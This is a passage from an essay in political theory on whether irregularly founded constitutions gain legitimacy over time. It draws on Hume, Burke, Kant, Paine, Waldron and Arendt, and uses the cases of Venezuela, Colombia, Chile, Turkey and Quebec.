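Both courts had to approve their assembly before they knew who would control it. Colombia's judges could not have known in October 1990 that the seats would be so evenly divided. Landau (2013), in *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong*, argues that constitution-makers should worry more about the worst outcome, and that two popular recommendations, wide participation and a specialized assembly, may make it more likely. Venezuela illustrates the danger. But it is hard to say who should restrain an assembly instead. Landau suggested in the same article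 that Egypt's army might be helping democracy by constraining the groups that dominated elections, but the army's overthrow of the elected president in July 2013 made that suggestion less convincing.

Landau and his co-author Rosalind Dixon think leaders like Chávez abused the idea of constituent power. Verdugo (2023) disagrees in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?* In the conventional theory, the people have unlimited power to abolish a constitution, and existing institutions may not stop them. An assembly that claims to act for the people and dismisses judges is therefore applying the theory rather than distorting it. Verdugo seems right. The Colombian ruling rested on much the same theory, and nothing in its reasoning would have prevented a leader like Chávez from doing the same in Colombia.

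He also poses a dilemma for scholars who want to save the theory by adding democratic conditions. Countries usually replace constitutions in a crisis, when fair and calm deliberation is unlikely, and a country that can deliberate that way probably doesn't need such a radical theory. Colombia is a partial exception, because its parties broadly agreed on change while the legal route was blocked. Even there, the agreement among rivals did more to justify the assembly than the claim that its power had no limits.

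### The assembly of 2017

In May 2017 Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, called another constituent assembly. The opposition had won control of the legislature in 2015, and mass protests were under way. Under the 1999 constitution, the people may convene an assembly and the president may take the initiative. Maduro treated the initiative as a power to convene one himself, and the Supreme Tribunal ruled that he did not need a referendum, although Chávez had held one before convening his assembly.

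The electoral rules favoured the government even more than in 1999. Most municipalities got one seat each, regardless of population, and 173 of the 545 seats went to groups such as workers, pensioners and students. The opposition boycotted the July election. The government claimed a turnout of 41.5%, but Smartmatic, the company that supplied the voting machines, said officials had inflated the count by at least a million votes.

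Venezuela's 2017 assembly removed the chief prosecutor, who had criticized Maduro, and took over the legislature's powers. It closed at the end of 2020 without producing a constitution. In *Constitution-Making and Authoritarianism in Venezuela*, Landau (2018) borrows Marx's phrase to call the 1999 assembly a tragedy and the 2017 assembly a farce.

Two weeks before the 2017 election, the opposition had held an unofficial vote and counted more than seven million participants. It asked them, among other things, whether the armed forces should defend the 1999 constitution, and almost all said yes. Many people who had opposed Chávez now wanted to keep his constitution, which is decent evidence that it had gained sociological legitimacy. But they were defending it against the government, and their support did not excuse the dismissals of 1999.

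### Both constitutions in 2026

Neither country has replaced its constitution since. Maduro proposed a broad reform in January 2025 but never put it to a vote. After US forces captured him in January 2026, the Supreme Tribunal told his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. It did not declare his office permanently vacant, a declaration that would have required an election within thirty days under the constitution.

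In Colombia, President Gustavo Petro, a former member of the M-19 who had long defended the 1991 constitution, called for a new assembly after Congress blocked several of his social reforms. In February 2026 he signed a petition for an assembly during a televised cabinet meeting, according to *Petro firma su apoyo a la Constituyente* (El País, 2026). The organizers needed more than two million valid signatures, and the next Congress would then have to decide whether to let the proposal proceed.

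The left did badly in the first round of the presidential election, and in early June the organizers withdrew the proposal. According to Radio Santa Fe's *Comité promotor retira proyecto de la Constituyente* (2026), Petro agreed, saying that the result reflected a division too deep for the people to convene an assembly. But the Cali newspaper El País reported the same day, in *Comité Promotor de la Constituyente aclaró que seguirá recolectando firmas* (2026), that some groups would keep collecting signatures. Analysts in Semana's *Tras la derrota en primera vuelta, la izquierda cambia de libreto* (2026) warned that the proposal would remain legally active until its sponsors dissolved their committee and withdrew it from Congress.

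Petro's supporters had a legal route to a constituent assembly, unlike the students of 1990. *El poder de una Asamblea Constituyente* (Colón-Ríos 2021) examines the powers of an assembly under Article 376 of the 1991 constitution, which lets Congress ask voters whether they want one. At least a third of all registered voters must say yes. That would now take nearly 14 million votes, more than the 11.3 million Petro received when he won the presidency in 2022. Barely a quarter of registered voters turned out in the December 1990 vote for the assembly that wrote this rule, too few to meet the threshold.

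## Legitimacy through duration

Colombia's constitution took effect in 1991 without a referendum, and Colombians have lived under it for thirty-five years. Its defenders could argue that this long life has made up for the missing vote. Lawyers use the term "prescription" for acquiring a right through long, undisturbed possession. The glossary in Early Modern Texts' edition of Edmund Burke gives the example of a public path through private land, where long use creates a right to walk. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Burke both argued that governments can acquire rights this way, though for different reasons.

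### Hume on usurpation and custom

Hume distinguished the reason for obeying any government at all from the reason for obeying a particular one. In *Of the Original Contract*, he argued that people should obey some government because society could not survive otherwise. He saw no need to base this duty on a promise made in an original contract between rulers and subjects, as many of his contemporaries did, because people have to keep promises for the same reason.

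The need for order gives people a reason to obey a ruler, but it doesn't settle which one. If they each obeyed whichever ruler they thought best, they would never agree, since even people who care only about the public good disagree about what it requires. In *Of the objects of allegiance*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume concludes that they need rules for identifying a ruler without having to judge who would govern best. Property rules similarly settle who owns a field without anyone having to judge who would farm it best. Hume lists five grounds for a ruler's title: long possession, present possession, conquest, succession and positive law.

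Long possession comes first because few governments would prove legitimate if judged by their origins. Almost all began in usurpation or rebellion, and "Time alone gives solidity to their right". People have a general sense that they owe loyalty to somebody, and the habit of obeying a certain family directs that loyalty to it. They may then consent willingly, but they do so because they think the ruler already has a title, so their consent cannot be the source of that title.

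Hume says that a man soon feels entitled to a horse he possesses, but that a century is hardly enough to establish a new government. A prince who already rules lawfully and takes extra powers needs less time. When Hume wrote, the kings of France had held absolute power for only two reigns, yet the French already found it absurd to talk of their liberties. By that reasoning, a lawful government that exceeds its powers should gain acceptance sooner than a general who seizes the whole state. But if a legislature suddenly replaced the entire system under which it held power, Hume thinks few subjects would feel bound by the change unless it plainly served the public good. The rest would feel free to return to the old government. His view of legislatures would also apply to a commission that was asked to redraft an electoral law and instead proclaimed a constitution.

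Hume also noticed that a usurper's standing can improve after his death. When William of Orange replaced James II in 1688, a majority of some seven hundred men in Parliament decided on the change for nearly ten million people. William's title was open to dispute at first, but by the time Hume wrote, three later monarchs had held the throne on the same basis, and he thought this had settled it. People accept the heirs and then treat the founder as having had the same right. Julius Caesar counts as the first Roman emperor because emperors followed him, while Sulla and Marius, whose titles were no worse, are remembered as tyrants.

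This is a psychological version of relation back, with no principal who approves anything. It makes the founder's right depend on luck. If Caesar's heir Octavian had lost the civil wars, Caesar would presumably rank with Sulla, even though Caesar's own actions would have been the same. This plausibly explains how founders get their reputations, but it gives us no reason to think that Caesar had the right to rule.

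Hume would resist this distinction. At the end of the essay he claims that general opinion is the only standard for settling moral controversies. If so, once nearly everyone regards a dynasty as lawful, its sociological legitimacy more or less becomes moral legitimacy. Much of his case for duration depends on this premise, which is hard to accept because most nations in most ages have approved of slavery.

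His argument from order still holds without it. Overthrowing a settled government usually gets people killed, which is a good reason to leave it alone, whoever founded it. But Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, quotes Hume's statement that the duty to obey ends when the interest behind it largely ends. The argument also gives subjects a reason not to rebel without giving the government a right to rule them, just as a hostage may have excellent reasons not to attack a captor who has no right to hold him.

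### Burke on long use

In May 1782 William Pitt the Younger asked the House of Commons to set up a committee on its own composition. Nearly empty old boroughs elected two members each, while Birmingham elected none. Burke drafted a speech against the motion but never gave it, probably because he needed Pitt's support for another bill. In the draft, *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament*, he says that the sole authority of the English constitution is that it has existed "time out of mind", and he calls prescription the most solid title to government as well as to property.

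Burke also argues that if a nation has long flourished under a system of government, people should presume that system is better than an untried one. He even thinks that long use is better evidence of a nation's choice than an election, because many generations have taken part and have adjusted the system to their habits. In his view, a crowd acting in a hurry is foolish, but "the species is wise" when it has time.

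This argument has some force, because institutions that many people have corrected over centuries may work for reasons that no reformer knows. But a system's survival shows what people chose only if they could have changed it. In 1782 the people with the power to redistribute seats held them or controlled who did, and the inhabitants of Birmingham could not vote the arrangement out. Parliament did not redistribute the seats until 1832. Burke's reply was to ask whether Warwick, which had members, was any richer or freer than Birmingham. That is a fair question, but it is about results, not choice. Burke himself says that a constitution should be tested by its effects, and according to the introduction to Liberty Fund's edition of his works, he held that long service to the people's welfare legitimated the British constitution. On that view, age creates only a presumption of legitimacy, which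 bad results could rebut.

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke attacks a founding that exceeded its mandate. The deputies who became France's National Assembly had arrived in 1789 with instructions from their voters. Burke argues that those instructions were their only source of authority, since the deputies were not following any settled law, and that they had departed from their instructions. He writes that prescription "mellows into legality governments that were violent in their commencement", but this takes long use, so the Assembly could not rely on it after hardly a year in power.

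Burke makes one exception to the requirement of age, for a government that was necessary when it began. If the Assembly had been a necessary substitute for a tyranny that the French had driven out, he argues, people would have accepted it at once. Edmund Randolph had defended the Philadelphia delegates on similar grounds.

Burke's other reasons protect whatever has become old. The Assembly was confiscating Church land, and he warned that no property is safe once a state ignores prescription. He also called the state a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, which no single generation may dissolve as it pleases. By these arguments, it was wrong to confiscate the land in 1790, but it would also have been wrong to return it to the Church in 1890, after families had farmed it for a hundred years. The same principles that make founders usurpers therefore justify keeping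 what they founded if it lasts.

### Kant and Paine on questioning origins

Hume had advised people to submit to the government they find, without "enquiring too curiously" into how it began. Immanuel Kant turned this advice into a duty. In his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argued that subjects should not investigate the origin of the power over them with a view to disobeying it, because people can have secure rights only under a common authority that settles their disputes. Someone who obeys only if he is satisfied about events centuries ago has gone back to being his own judge.

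Kant thought rebellion was always wrong, but he also held that once a revolution has succeeded, its unlawful beginning does not release anyone from the duty to obey the new constitution. On this view the duty begins as soon as the new order is in place, and the passage of time adds nothing to it. So Kant isn't really defending prescription, although people often mention him alongside those who do.

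Citizens may still criticize the founders. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* points out that Kant wanted a robust public sphere that could criticize the state and encourage reform. A historian may publish proof that the constitution began in fraud, as long as she still obeys the law. An obvious objection is that this duty to obey protects a usurper from the day he wins. Some interpreters, such as Arthur Ripstein, reply that for Kant a regime of mere force is not a legal order, so nobody owes it obedience. That reply excludes the worst regimes, but citizens would still owe obedience to a competent usurper who keeps the courts open.

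Thomas Paine denied that a wrong becomes less wrong with age. In *Dissertation on the First Principles of Government*, he asked whether hereditary rule, which could not have begun as a right, could have become one over time. He thought the idea absurd because time has no effect on principles. In *Rights of Man*, he had already attacked the Parliament of 1688 for claiming to bind the English "to the end of time". He argued that people who did not yet exist could neither give nor withhold consent, so the dead never had any authority over them to pass on.

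Paine's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ancestors can hand down a right to rule, but it applies to lawful foundings as much as to unlawful ones. Even if the Philadelphia delegates had followed Article XIII and every state legislature had agreed, they still could not have bound the Americans of 2026, on Paine's view. If he is right, any constitution needs a justification in the present, and the founders' breach matters much less than their critics suppose.

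Paine is also right that time alone doesn't change right and wrong. But what happens during that time can make a difference, just as a debt doesn't weaken with age but ends if somebody pays it.

### What changes as the years pass

Over time, people come to rely on the new laws. They buy land, marry and save for retirement under them, and most had no part in the founding. The New Zealand legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes an argument of this kind in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), which is mainly about land taken from indigenous peoples. He imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own water hole. One group forces its way into another's, which is unjust because the intruders already have enough water. Then a drought dries up every water hole except that one. The intruders now have a right to share it, since they would otherwise die, so their use of it is no longer unjust.

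In Waldron's example, the drought removes the injustice, not the passage of time. The intruders gain only a share and have no right to shut the first group out. If a constitution has become indispensable to the people who live under it, they have a reason to keep a working legal order and to change it carefully. That doesn't give the founders or their successors a right to stay in charge, and it doesn't always require keeping the same constitution. When Colombia replaced its 1886 constitution after 105 years, people's marriages remained valid and they kept their land.

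Time also produces a record of how well an order governs, and people who praise an old constitution are often praising that record. But they could judge the record directly, and ten years of good government should count for more than a hundred years of bad. Age is a rough substitute for the record, useful mainly where evidence of how the order governed is poor.

The people whom the founders wronged eventually die. If the wrong was a single act, such as jailing the newspaper editor, his death may end the claim or leave his heirs with a claim for money. But if the wrong was to rule people without their authority, each new citizen is in the same position as those who died. Hume pointed out that human generations do not replace one another all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do. People are born and die every hour, so no generation can choose its government together. He took this as a reason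 for the young to accept the existing constitution. It also means that the replacement of one generation by the next is not by itself a new decision about the government.

The most promising explanation of how duration could confer legitimacy is that the people have had repeated chances to object. In the oldest version of this argument, anyone who stays in a country consents to its government. Hume's reply, still the best known, is that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. He compares the labourer to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep, and who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

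The American philosopher A. John Simmons explained when silence amounts to consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). If a chairman tells his board the next meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections, members who say nothing have agreed. They knew silence would count as agreement, they had time and an easy way to object, and objecting would have done them little harm. Living in a country meets none of these conditions. Nobody tells residents that staying counts as agreement, and the only way to refuse is to give up their home, their work and probably most of their friends.

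Simmons's conditions are demanding, and a free election does not fully meet them either, since voting for lower taxes is not agreeing to the constitution. But regular elections give voters an easy way to object if parties that want a new constitution can campaign and win. If voters have passed up ten such chances, that is decent evidence that most of them accept the constitutional order. The evidence is weaker if the amendment rules are so strict that even a large majority would fail to change the constitution.

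### What adverse possession requires

In many legal systems, a squatter who occupies somebody else's land for long enough becomes its owner. Lawyers call this adverse possession. The period is twelve years for unregistered land in England and often between ten and twenty in American states. The squatter must occupy the land openly, continuously and without the owner's permission. Many American states suspend the period if the owner was a child, mentally incapable or in prison when the squatter moved in.

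English law is now stricter for registered land. After ten years the squatter has to apply to the land registry, which notifies the owner, and an owner who objects usually has two more years to evict him. Roman law was stricter in another way, since long possession alone could not make anyone the owner of stolen goods or of land seized by force.

These rules make more sense if the owner's failure to act counts against him only when he could have acted. A hidden occupation doesn't count because he had no reason to sue, and time in prison often doesn't count because he could hardly do so. A founding should meet the same two requirements. The founders must not hide what they did, for example by falsifying a vote, and the people must have somewhere to take their complaint. Under a government that appoints the judges and bans opposition parties, the people are in much the same position as the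 imprisoned owner, so those years should not count against them.

By this test, time plausibly began to count toward the legitimacy of de Gaulle's constitution in metropolitan France in 1958, because opponents could campaign against it from the start. It did not begin to count for Algerians, who voted under the army's supervision. In Venezuela, time may have begun to count in 1999 and stopped at some point under Chávez or Maduro, though the date would be hard to agree on.

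American courts usually date the squatter's title from the day he moved in, so the former owner cannot claim rent for the years before he gained it. That would be a harsh rule for a constitution. A people that let its chance to object pass may have to accept the order from now on, but that does not justify denying the editor compensation.

Hume thought that public power needed looser rules than property. If anyone who had taken a field could keep it, the law would encourage theft, whereas removing a government usually means bloodshed. He is right that removing a government usually does more harm than evicting a squatter. But that harm is a reason to tolerate the government and doesn't give it a right to rule, just as a squatter's title never depended on the harm of evicting him.

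### Governments that last through repression

An order can last because people accept it or because they are afraid to oppose it, and we can't tell which from its duration alone. Hume imagined a usurper who rules for ten or twelve years with garrisons so well placed that nobody even complains. If the people secretly hate him, Hume says, they have not consented. He also explained how a ruler can control a hundred times as many people as support him. Even the men who carry out his orders may want him gone, but the ruler stops his opponents from finding out how numerous they are, so each of them is afraid to move first.

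East Germany lasted for four decades in much this way. In 1986 the ruling party's list officially won more than 99% of the vote. In the free election of March 1990, the same party, under a new name, won about 16%.

The better a government is at suppressing opposition, the less its constitution's survival shows that people accept it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a people is equally likely to accept or reject its constitution. If opponents can organize and vote, an accepted constitution might have a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, and a rejected one a 20% chance. Lasting that long then raises the probability of acceptance from 50% to 75%. If the government jails its opponents, the rejected constitution's chance might rise to 50% while the accepted one's stays at 60%. Fifty years of survival then raises the probability of acceptance only to about 55%.

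Hume argues that a usurper who still lacks his subjects' consent after twelve years may found a dynasty that has a good title after a century. Custom gradually changes people's minds, so the great-grandchildren sincerely regard the ruling family as their own. However, the family has also had a century to influence what children are taught. Nor does time always bring acceptance. Hume notes that the house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years, yet support for its Yorkist rivals seemed to grow daily. Some modern constitutions have also lasted for decades without their critics forgetting how they began.

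If staying in power long enough gives a ruler the right to rule, repression both keeps him in power now and brings him closer to that right. Waldron admits that his argument creates a similar incentive, since wrongdoers may hold on to what they took in the hope that the victims' claim will fade. The best remedy is to count only the years in which people could publish, organize and win office, so that a ruler gains no right to rule by jailing his opponents.

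Burke could answer that his test of good effects already excludes tyrants. In the *Reflections* he says that if a people under an old government is happy, united, wealthy and powerful, "we presume the rest". This test would rule out a government that starves its people. But outsiders can measure wealth and power more easily than happiness, especially when the government imprisons critics who say that people are unhappy.

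### Arendt on founding and augmentation

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that a political order gets its authority from its founding and keeps it by remembering and enlarging what the founders began. She disagreed about the source of authority with Hume, who thought that most governments had better not examine their origins. She pointed out that the Latin *auctoritas* (authority) comes from a verb meaning "to augment". In *On Revolution* (1963) she argued that the American Constitution drew its authority from the act of founding, in which people had deliberated together and bound themselves by mutual promises. Later generations augmented the Constitution by amending it.

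On this account, fifty years matter because of what citizens did in that time. The account handles repression well, since a garrison that keeps people quiet adds nothing to the founding. The Bill of Rights is a good example of augmentation because it answered objections from some of the founders' opponents.

But the founding matters much more in her view than in Hume's, and she admits that every beginning is to some extent arbitrary. Topf (2019) argues in *Foundation and Revolution* that she never explains how such a beginning became legitimate and stable. She falls back on social contract theory and traces American legitimacy to the Mayflower Compact, the agreement English settlers signed in 1620. Topf replies that the people who wrote the first state constitutions never relied on that argument. He adds that the French also believed in popular sovereignty and a social compact, yet by a count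 he quotes, they replaced their constitution fourteen times between 1789 and 1875.

His own explanation is based on what happened after the revolution began. Eleven American states wrote constitutions between 1776 and 1780, and he argues that people trusted these written and printed documents as solid things they had made to last. This is plausible, but the French wrote and printed their constitutions too. It also explains why Americans saw their constitutions as legitimate, but doesn't show whether they were right.

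Arendt's theory at least offers a way to compare irregular foundings. A breach of the old amendment rules would matter less to her than whether people had really deliberated and promised. Rhode Island's promise of 1790 was a poor one by that standard, because its convention made it under threat of trade sanctions. Venezuela's 1999 assembly also does badly, because Chávez's side held nearly every seat and had little need to deliberate with opponents.

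## Constitutions that last without losing their stigma

Military governments gave Chile its constitution in 1980 and Turkey its constitution in 1982, and Canada adopted a major constitutional settlement in 1982 without Quebec's consent. All three have lasted more than forty years, but Chileans, Turks and Quebecers still question their origins. Hume expected people to stop asking how a government began once they had lived under it long enough. Here, a constitution carries a stigma if a substantial part of the public thinks its origin still counts against it. Even a lawful and fairly just constitution can have this defect in sociological legitimacy.

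### Chile's plebiscite and its repairs

General Augusto Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973. When he held a public vote on his rule in January 1978, he refused to call it a plebiscite, because a plebiscite needed electoral rolls and an electoral law. On 11 September 1980 he held a vote on a new constitution and called it a plebiscite, although there were still no electoral rolls or electoral law. The regime had banned political parties and suspended freedom of assembly. It reported 69% in favour, and opponents made hundreds of complaints of fraud. The same vote kept Pinochet in office for eight more years, though in practice he would also have stayed if the No side had won.

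Nobody could check the result of Chile's 1980 plebiscite because there were no voter rolls. The military's role in organizing the vote doesn't by itself make the result worthless, since a dictatorship can lose a plebiscite, as Uruguay's generals did that November.

Pinochet's own constitution then contributed to his removal by requiring another plebiscite, in 1988, on whether he should stay in power. This time there were electoral rolls and a legal opposition, and he lost by 56% to 44%. The regime and the opposition agreed on 54 amendments, which 91% of voters approved in July 1989. Since a No would have kept the unamended text, even voters who detested the constitution had good reason to vote Yes. They were limiting a loss, and in private law, limiting a loss doesn't excuse the agent who caused it.

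Several rules still protected the old regime's supporters. Atria (2023), in *El plebiscito de diciembre y la suerte del proceso constituyente chileno*, calls them locks. Each electoral district had two seats, and a list needed twice its rival's votes to win both, so a list that lost 66% to 34% still won half the seats. Many important laws needed the votes of four-sevenths of all members of Congress, and the Constitutional Court could strike down laws that passed. Changing any of these rules required three-fifths or two-thirds of members.

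In 2005 President Ricardo Lagos removed the appointed senators and replaced Pinochet's signature on the constitution with his own. He celebrated a new constitution "born in democracy", while the right insisted that it was only a reform. When the left later campaigned for a replacement, the right dated the constitution to 2005, and Lagos and his allies said it was still Pinochet's. Before a vote in December 2023, the right went back to saying that 2005 was only a reform, hoping to embarrass opponents who would have to defend a text they had attacked.

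Fernando Atria, a constitutional lawyer on the left, proposes a criterion that doesn't depend on who applies it. He argues that a constitution is a basic decision about common life, which the text only expresses. In his view, the decision of 1980 was to stop the people from acting politically. He therefore wrote in 2013 that removing every lock that enforced this decision would create a new constitution, even if nobody touched the rest. Congress replaced the electoral system in 2015, lowered the threshold for amendments to four-sevenths in 2022, and, from 2023, let an absolute majority pass the protected laws. The Court kept its powers, but Atria thinks its new members no longer use them as a lock.

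By Atria's own test, then, Pinochet's constitution is gone, but he doesn't regard what remains as legitimate. He describes it as leftover rules with no basic decision behind them. In a 2011 interview reprinted in El Mostrador's *Conversaciones democráticas* (2026), the socialist politician Luis Maira warned that removing the authoritarian provisions would not solve the problem of democratic legitimacy.

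### Whether two rejections endorsed the old text

After mass protests in Chile in October 2019, the parties agreed to ask voters whether they wanted a new constitution. In October 2020, 78% said yes on a turnout of 51%, so about 40% of registered voters voted for one. The left and independents were strong in the elected convention that wrote the first draft. In September 2022, with voting now compulsory, 62% rejected that draft. A second body, with a right-wing majority, wrote another. According to Sur's *Reflexiones sobre el doble rechazo constitucional chileno*, 55.76% rejected that one on 17 December 2023, and the 1980 constitution stayed in force.

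The political scientist Mauricio Morales thinks that voters reaffirmed the old constitution by rejecting two proposed replacements. In *La Constitución como fetiche*, he points out that the centre-right was its main defender in 2022 and that much of the centre-left defended it in 2023. An essay in Faro en Debate (2024) questions the premise that the constitution was illegitimate, since that premise had produced the two rejected proposals. Defenders can add that governments of both left and right have ruled under it.

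Atria reads the same votes as protest. In his view, Chileans rejected the existing institutions in 2020 and then rejected whatever politicians offered them, so every vote was "negation, negation, negation". After the second defeat, he argued in *Después del 17 de diciembre* that the country still had its crisis of legitimacy and had lost the means of resolving it. He had sat in the convention whose draft failed in 2022, and his reading is suspiciously hard to refute because it counts both a Yes and a No as rejection of the system.

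He is right, though, that a vote against a draft is weak evidence of what voters think of the text it would have replaced. Suppose the same people voted in 2022 and 2023. About 38% approved the first draft and 44% the second. If nobody approved both, only 18% rejected both, and some of those may have wanted a third draft. If everyone who rejected the second had also rejected the first, 56% rejected both. So the old constitution could have survived both votes even if it was the first choice of fewer than one voter in five.

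A constitution that is almost everyone's second choice still has some value, because a constitution has to be tolerable to people who disagree. The expected result of a No also changed between the two votes. In 2022 some campaigners for rejection had promised another attempt, so a No could be a vote to try again. In 2023 both sides said the vote would close the process, which made a No much closer to a decision to keep what Chile had. The 2023 No is decent evidence of acquiescence in a free country, but it wasn't ratification, because voters weren't asked to approve the 1980 constitution, let alone what the junta had done to impose it.

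Later events support Morales more than Atria. In 2026 President José Antonio Kast proposed a new state of emergency with wide presidential powers, and the left invoked the constitution against him. Morales cites a poll from August in which 61% said the state already had the tools to fight organized crime and 33% wanted a constitutional reform. Vatel (2026), in *Enrique Navarro y reforma constitucional de seguridad*, reports that Enrique Navarro, a former president of the Constitutional Court, attributes the public's reluctance to "constitutional fatigue". Fatigue could explain the poll even if the public has no affection for the constitution. But the opposition is using the text to restrain a president, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chile no longer has a constitution.

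### Turkey's convicted author

General Kenan Evren led the coup of 12 September 1980, dissolved parliament and had an appointed assembly draft a constitution. In a referendum on 7 November 1982, 91.4% of voters approved it, on a turnout of 91.3%. The generals had forbidden criticism of the speeches in which Evren promoted it, and anyone who stayed away without an excuse lost the right to vote for five years. Approving the constitution also made Evren president for seven years, so voters could not accept it without accepting him. Rejecting it would presumably have left the generals in power with no date for elections.

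Turks have since changed much of the text. 24 Chasa's *Ердоган поиска нова конституция на Турция* counts 21 rounds of amendment up to 2017. A 1987 referendum lifted a ban on 242 politicians by a margin of about 75,000 votes out of 23 million. A 2010 referendum removed the immunity the generals had given themselves, which allowed a court to sentence Evren to life imprisonment in 2014. He died the next year, before his appeal was over. In 2017, under emergency rule, 51.4% of voters approved replacing the parliamentary system with an executive presidency, which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan now holds.

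When parliament reopened on 1 October 2026, Erdoğan again asked for a new constitution. Hürriyet Daily News' *Erdoğan pushes for new charter as parliament reopens* reports that he conceded amendments had largely removed the current constitution's structural flaws. But he objected that it still carries the "label of the coup period" and the signatures of men whom a court convicted. He said removing this stain would be reason enough on its own to replace it.

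This complaint is focused more than most on the constitution's origins, and Erdoğan, who makes it, has gained more than anyone from the amended text. That text also limits presidents to two terms, with a narrow exception for early elections, and opponents suspect that he mainly wants to stand again. They may be right, but people were calling for a civilian constitution decades before he became president.

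Erdoğan doesn't have the votes. Parliament has 600 members, and an amendment needs 360 votes to reach a referendum and 400 to pass without one. The ruling bloc had 322 in February, and the main opposition party was hesitant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AKP prepares to hand new charter draft to Erdoğan*. Erdoğan's adviser Mehmet Uçum thinks drafting could become realistic after the 2028 elections. In Daily Sabah's *Top Erdoğan adviser signals groundwork for new constitution*, he says the amendment procedure can't simply apply to an entirely new text, which would need a referendum even if all 600 members supported it.

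A compulsory referendum would improve on 1982, provided people could campaign freely against the draft. But Uçum doesn't say what would replace the rest of the procedure, including the majority needed to propose a text. Critics say that nobody now holds the constituent power to write one. Parliament's speaker, Numan Kurtulmuş, answers in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye can achieve new constitution in 2026-2027* that these critics are denying the nation this power. The Venezuelan assembly of 1999 also relied on the idea that the nation holds constituent power, so Turkey could end up replacing one irregularly founded constitution with another.

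### Canada without Quebec

Until 1982 only the British Parliament could amend the main parts of Canada's constitution, because Canadian governments had never agreed on how to amend it themselves. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau decided to ask Britain to transfer that power to Canada, a step known as patriation, and to add a charter of rights to the constitution. Eight of the ten provinces objected.

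In the Patriation Reference of 28 September 1981, the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two that the federal Parliament could legally make the request without the provinces' consent. It also held, by six to three, that doing so would breach a constitutional convention, an established rule of political practice that courts may recognize but don't enforce. The convention required a "substantial degree" of provincial consent, and two provinces weren't enough.

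Trudeau went back to the premiers, and in November nine of them accepted a revised plan. René Lévesque, Quebec's separatist premier, refused. The new constitution took effect on 17 April 1982 without a referendum. Quebec had asked the courts whether convention gave it a veto. Ten days before the constitution took effect, Quebec's Court of Appeal ruled that it did not, and the Supreme Court agreed that December.

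So the plan of early 1981 was lawful but unconstitutional in the broader sense, while the one Canada adopted probably met both standards, which is a good answer to the charge of illegality. Nearly all of Quebec's members of the federal Parliament also voted for the adopted plan, which is a fair answer to the claim that Quebecers had no voice. But Quebec's legislature rejected the terms, and the constitution applied there anyway.

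Two attempts to obtain Quebec's agreement failed. The Meech Lake Accord of 1987 would have recognized the province as a "distinct society", but it needed the approval of all ten provincial legislatures, and Manitoba and Newfoundland had not approved it by the June 1990 deadline. The broader Charlottetown Accord went to a referendum in October 1992, and 55% of Canadians voted No, as did 57% of Quebecers. Many opponents in Quebec thought it gave the province too little, while opponents elsewhere often thought it gave Quebec too much.

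Nobody treats Quebec's No vote as approval of the 1982 settlement, although the vote left that settlement in force. Anyone who thinks Chileans endorsed their constitution by rejecting replacements in 2022 and 2023 has to explain why Quebec is different. The best explanation is that Chile's second vote came with an understanding that the search for a new constitution was over, and Quebec's major parties never accepted such an understanding.

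Canada has amended its constitution about a dozen times since 1982, mostly on matters that concerned a single province. Quebec hasn't signed the constitution, but it asked for one of those amendments in 1997 to reorganize its school boards.

The separatist Parti Québécois, which shares this grievance, returned to government in October 2026 with a minority. A 2022 provincial law had freed members of Quebec's legislature from having to swear loyalty to the king, but on 23 November a judge suspended it, remarking that the constitution "is not an à la carte menu". Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon still refused to swear, saying that the population had never accepted the constitution and that it came from conquest and colonialism, according to Crónica's *El primer ministro de Quebec desafía a Ottawa* (2026). Global News' *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against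 Ottawa* reports that an appeal court restored the law a week later while the case continues.

The oath comes from the Constitution Act of 1867. The events of 1982 have apparently become a reason to resent much older rules as well.

### Why the stigma lasts

| Vote | Result | Turnout | Fallback after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile 1980, constitution | 69% Yes, as reported | No rolls | Junta stays |
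| Chile 1989, 54 amendments | 91% Yes | 94% | Unamended 1980 text |
| Chile 2020, whether to replace it | 78% Yes | 51% | Existing text |
| Chile 2022, first draft | 62% No | 86% | Existing text, probably another draft |
| Chile 2023, second draft | 56% No | About 85% | Existing text |
| Turkey 1982, constitution and president | 91% Yes | 91% | Generals stay |
| Turkey 2017, executive presidency | 51% Yes | 85% | Parliamentary system |
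| Canada 1982 | No popular vote | – | Quebec's refusal had no effect |
| Canada 1992, Charlottetown | 55% No | 75% | 1982 settlement |

Doubtful origins alone don't explain the stigma. *The Issue of the “Legitimacy” of the Latest Chilean Constitutions* (2023) argues that Chile's 1833 and 1925 constitutions had origins at least as doubtful as those of the 1980 constitution, yet Chileans don't stigmatize them.

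The advantages a constitution gives its founders explain some of the difference. The 1925 constitution let the socialist Salvador Allende win the presidency in 1970, whereas for decades the 1980 text gave the losing side half the seats in most districts. Demands to replace it have faded since Congress removed the locks, as we would expect if these advantages mattered, though two exhausting campaigns could have had the same effect. But the advantages can't explain all of it. Revista Mensaje (2024), following Sergio Verdugo, describes how the case for replacement shifted from the imposition of the text to its economic model and then to the locks. In Turkey, the complaint has continued even after the generals lost their privileges.

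A named author makes a constitution's origins easy to remember. Erdoğan can attack Turkey's constitution by pointing to Evren's signature, with little need to discuss its articles. Yet Lagos removed Pinochet's signature from Chile's constitution, and his own allies soon went back to calling it Pinochet's. The French constitution of 1958 has an equally famous author, but opponents who once called it a coup later governed under it.

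Quebec fits a different explanation, which is that the stigma lasts because an identifiable group never agreed. That group has a legislature, which can repeat its refusal long after everyone who took part in 1981 has died. Pinochet's opponents had no such institution, and they could win national elections and change the text themselves. Even Rhode Island eventually ratified under pressure, after which it could no longer argue that it had never consented. Quebec has never taken an equivalent step.

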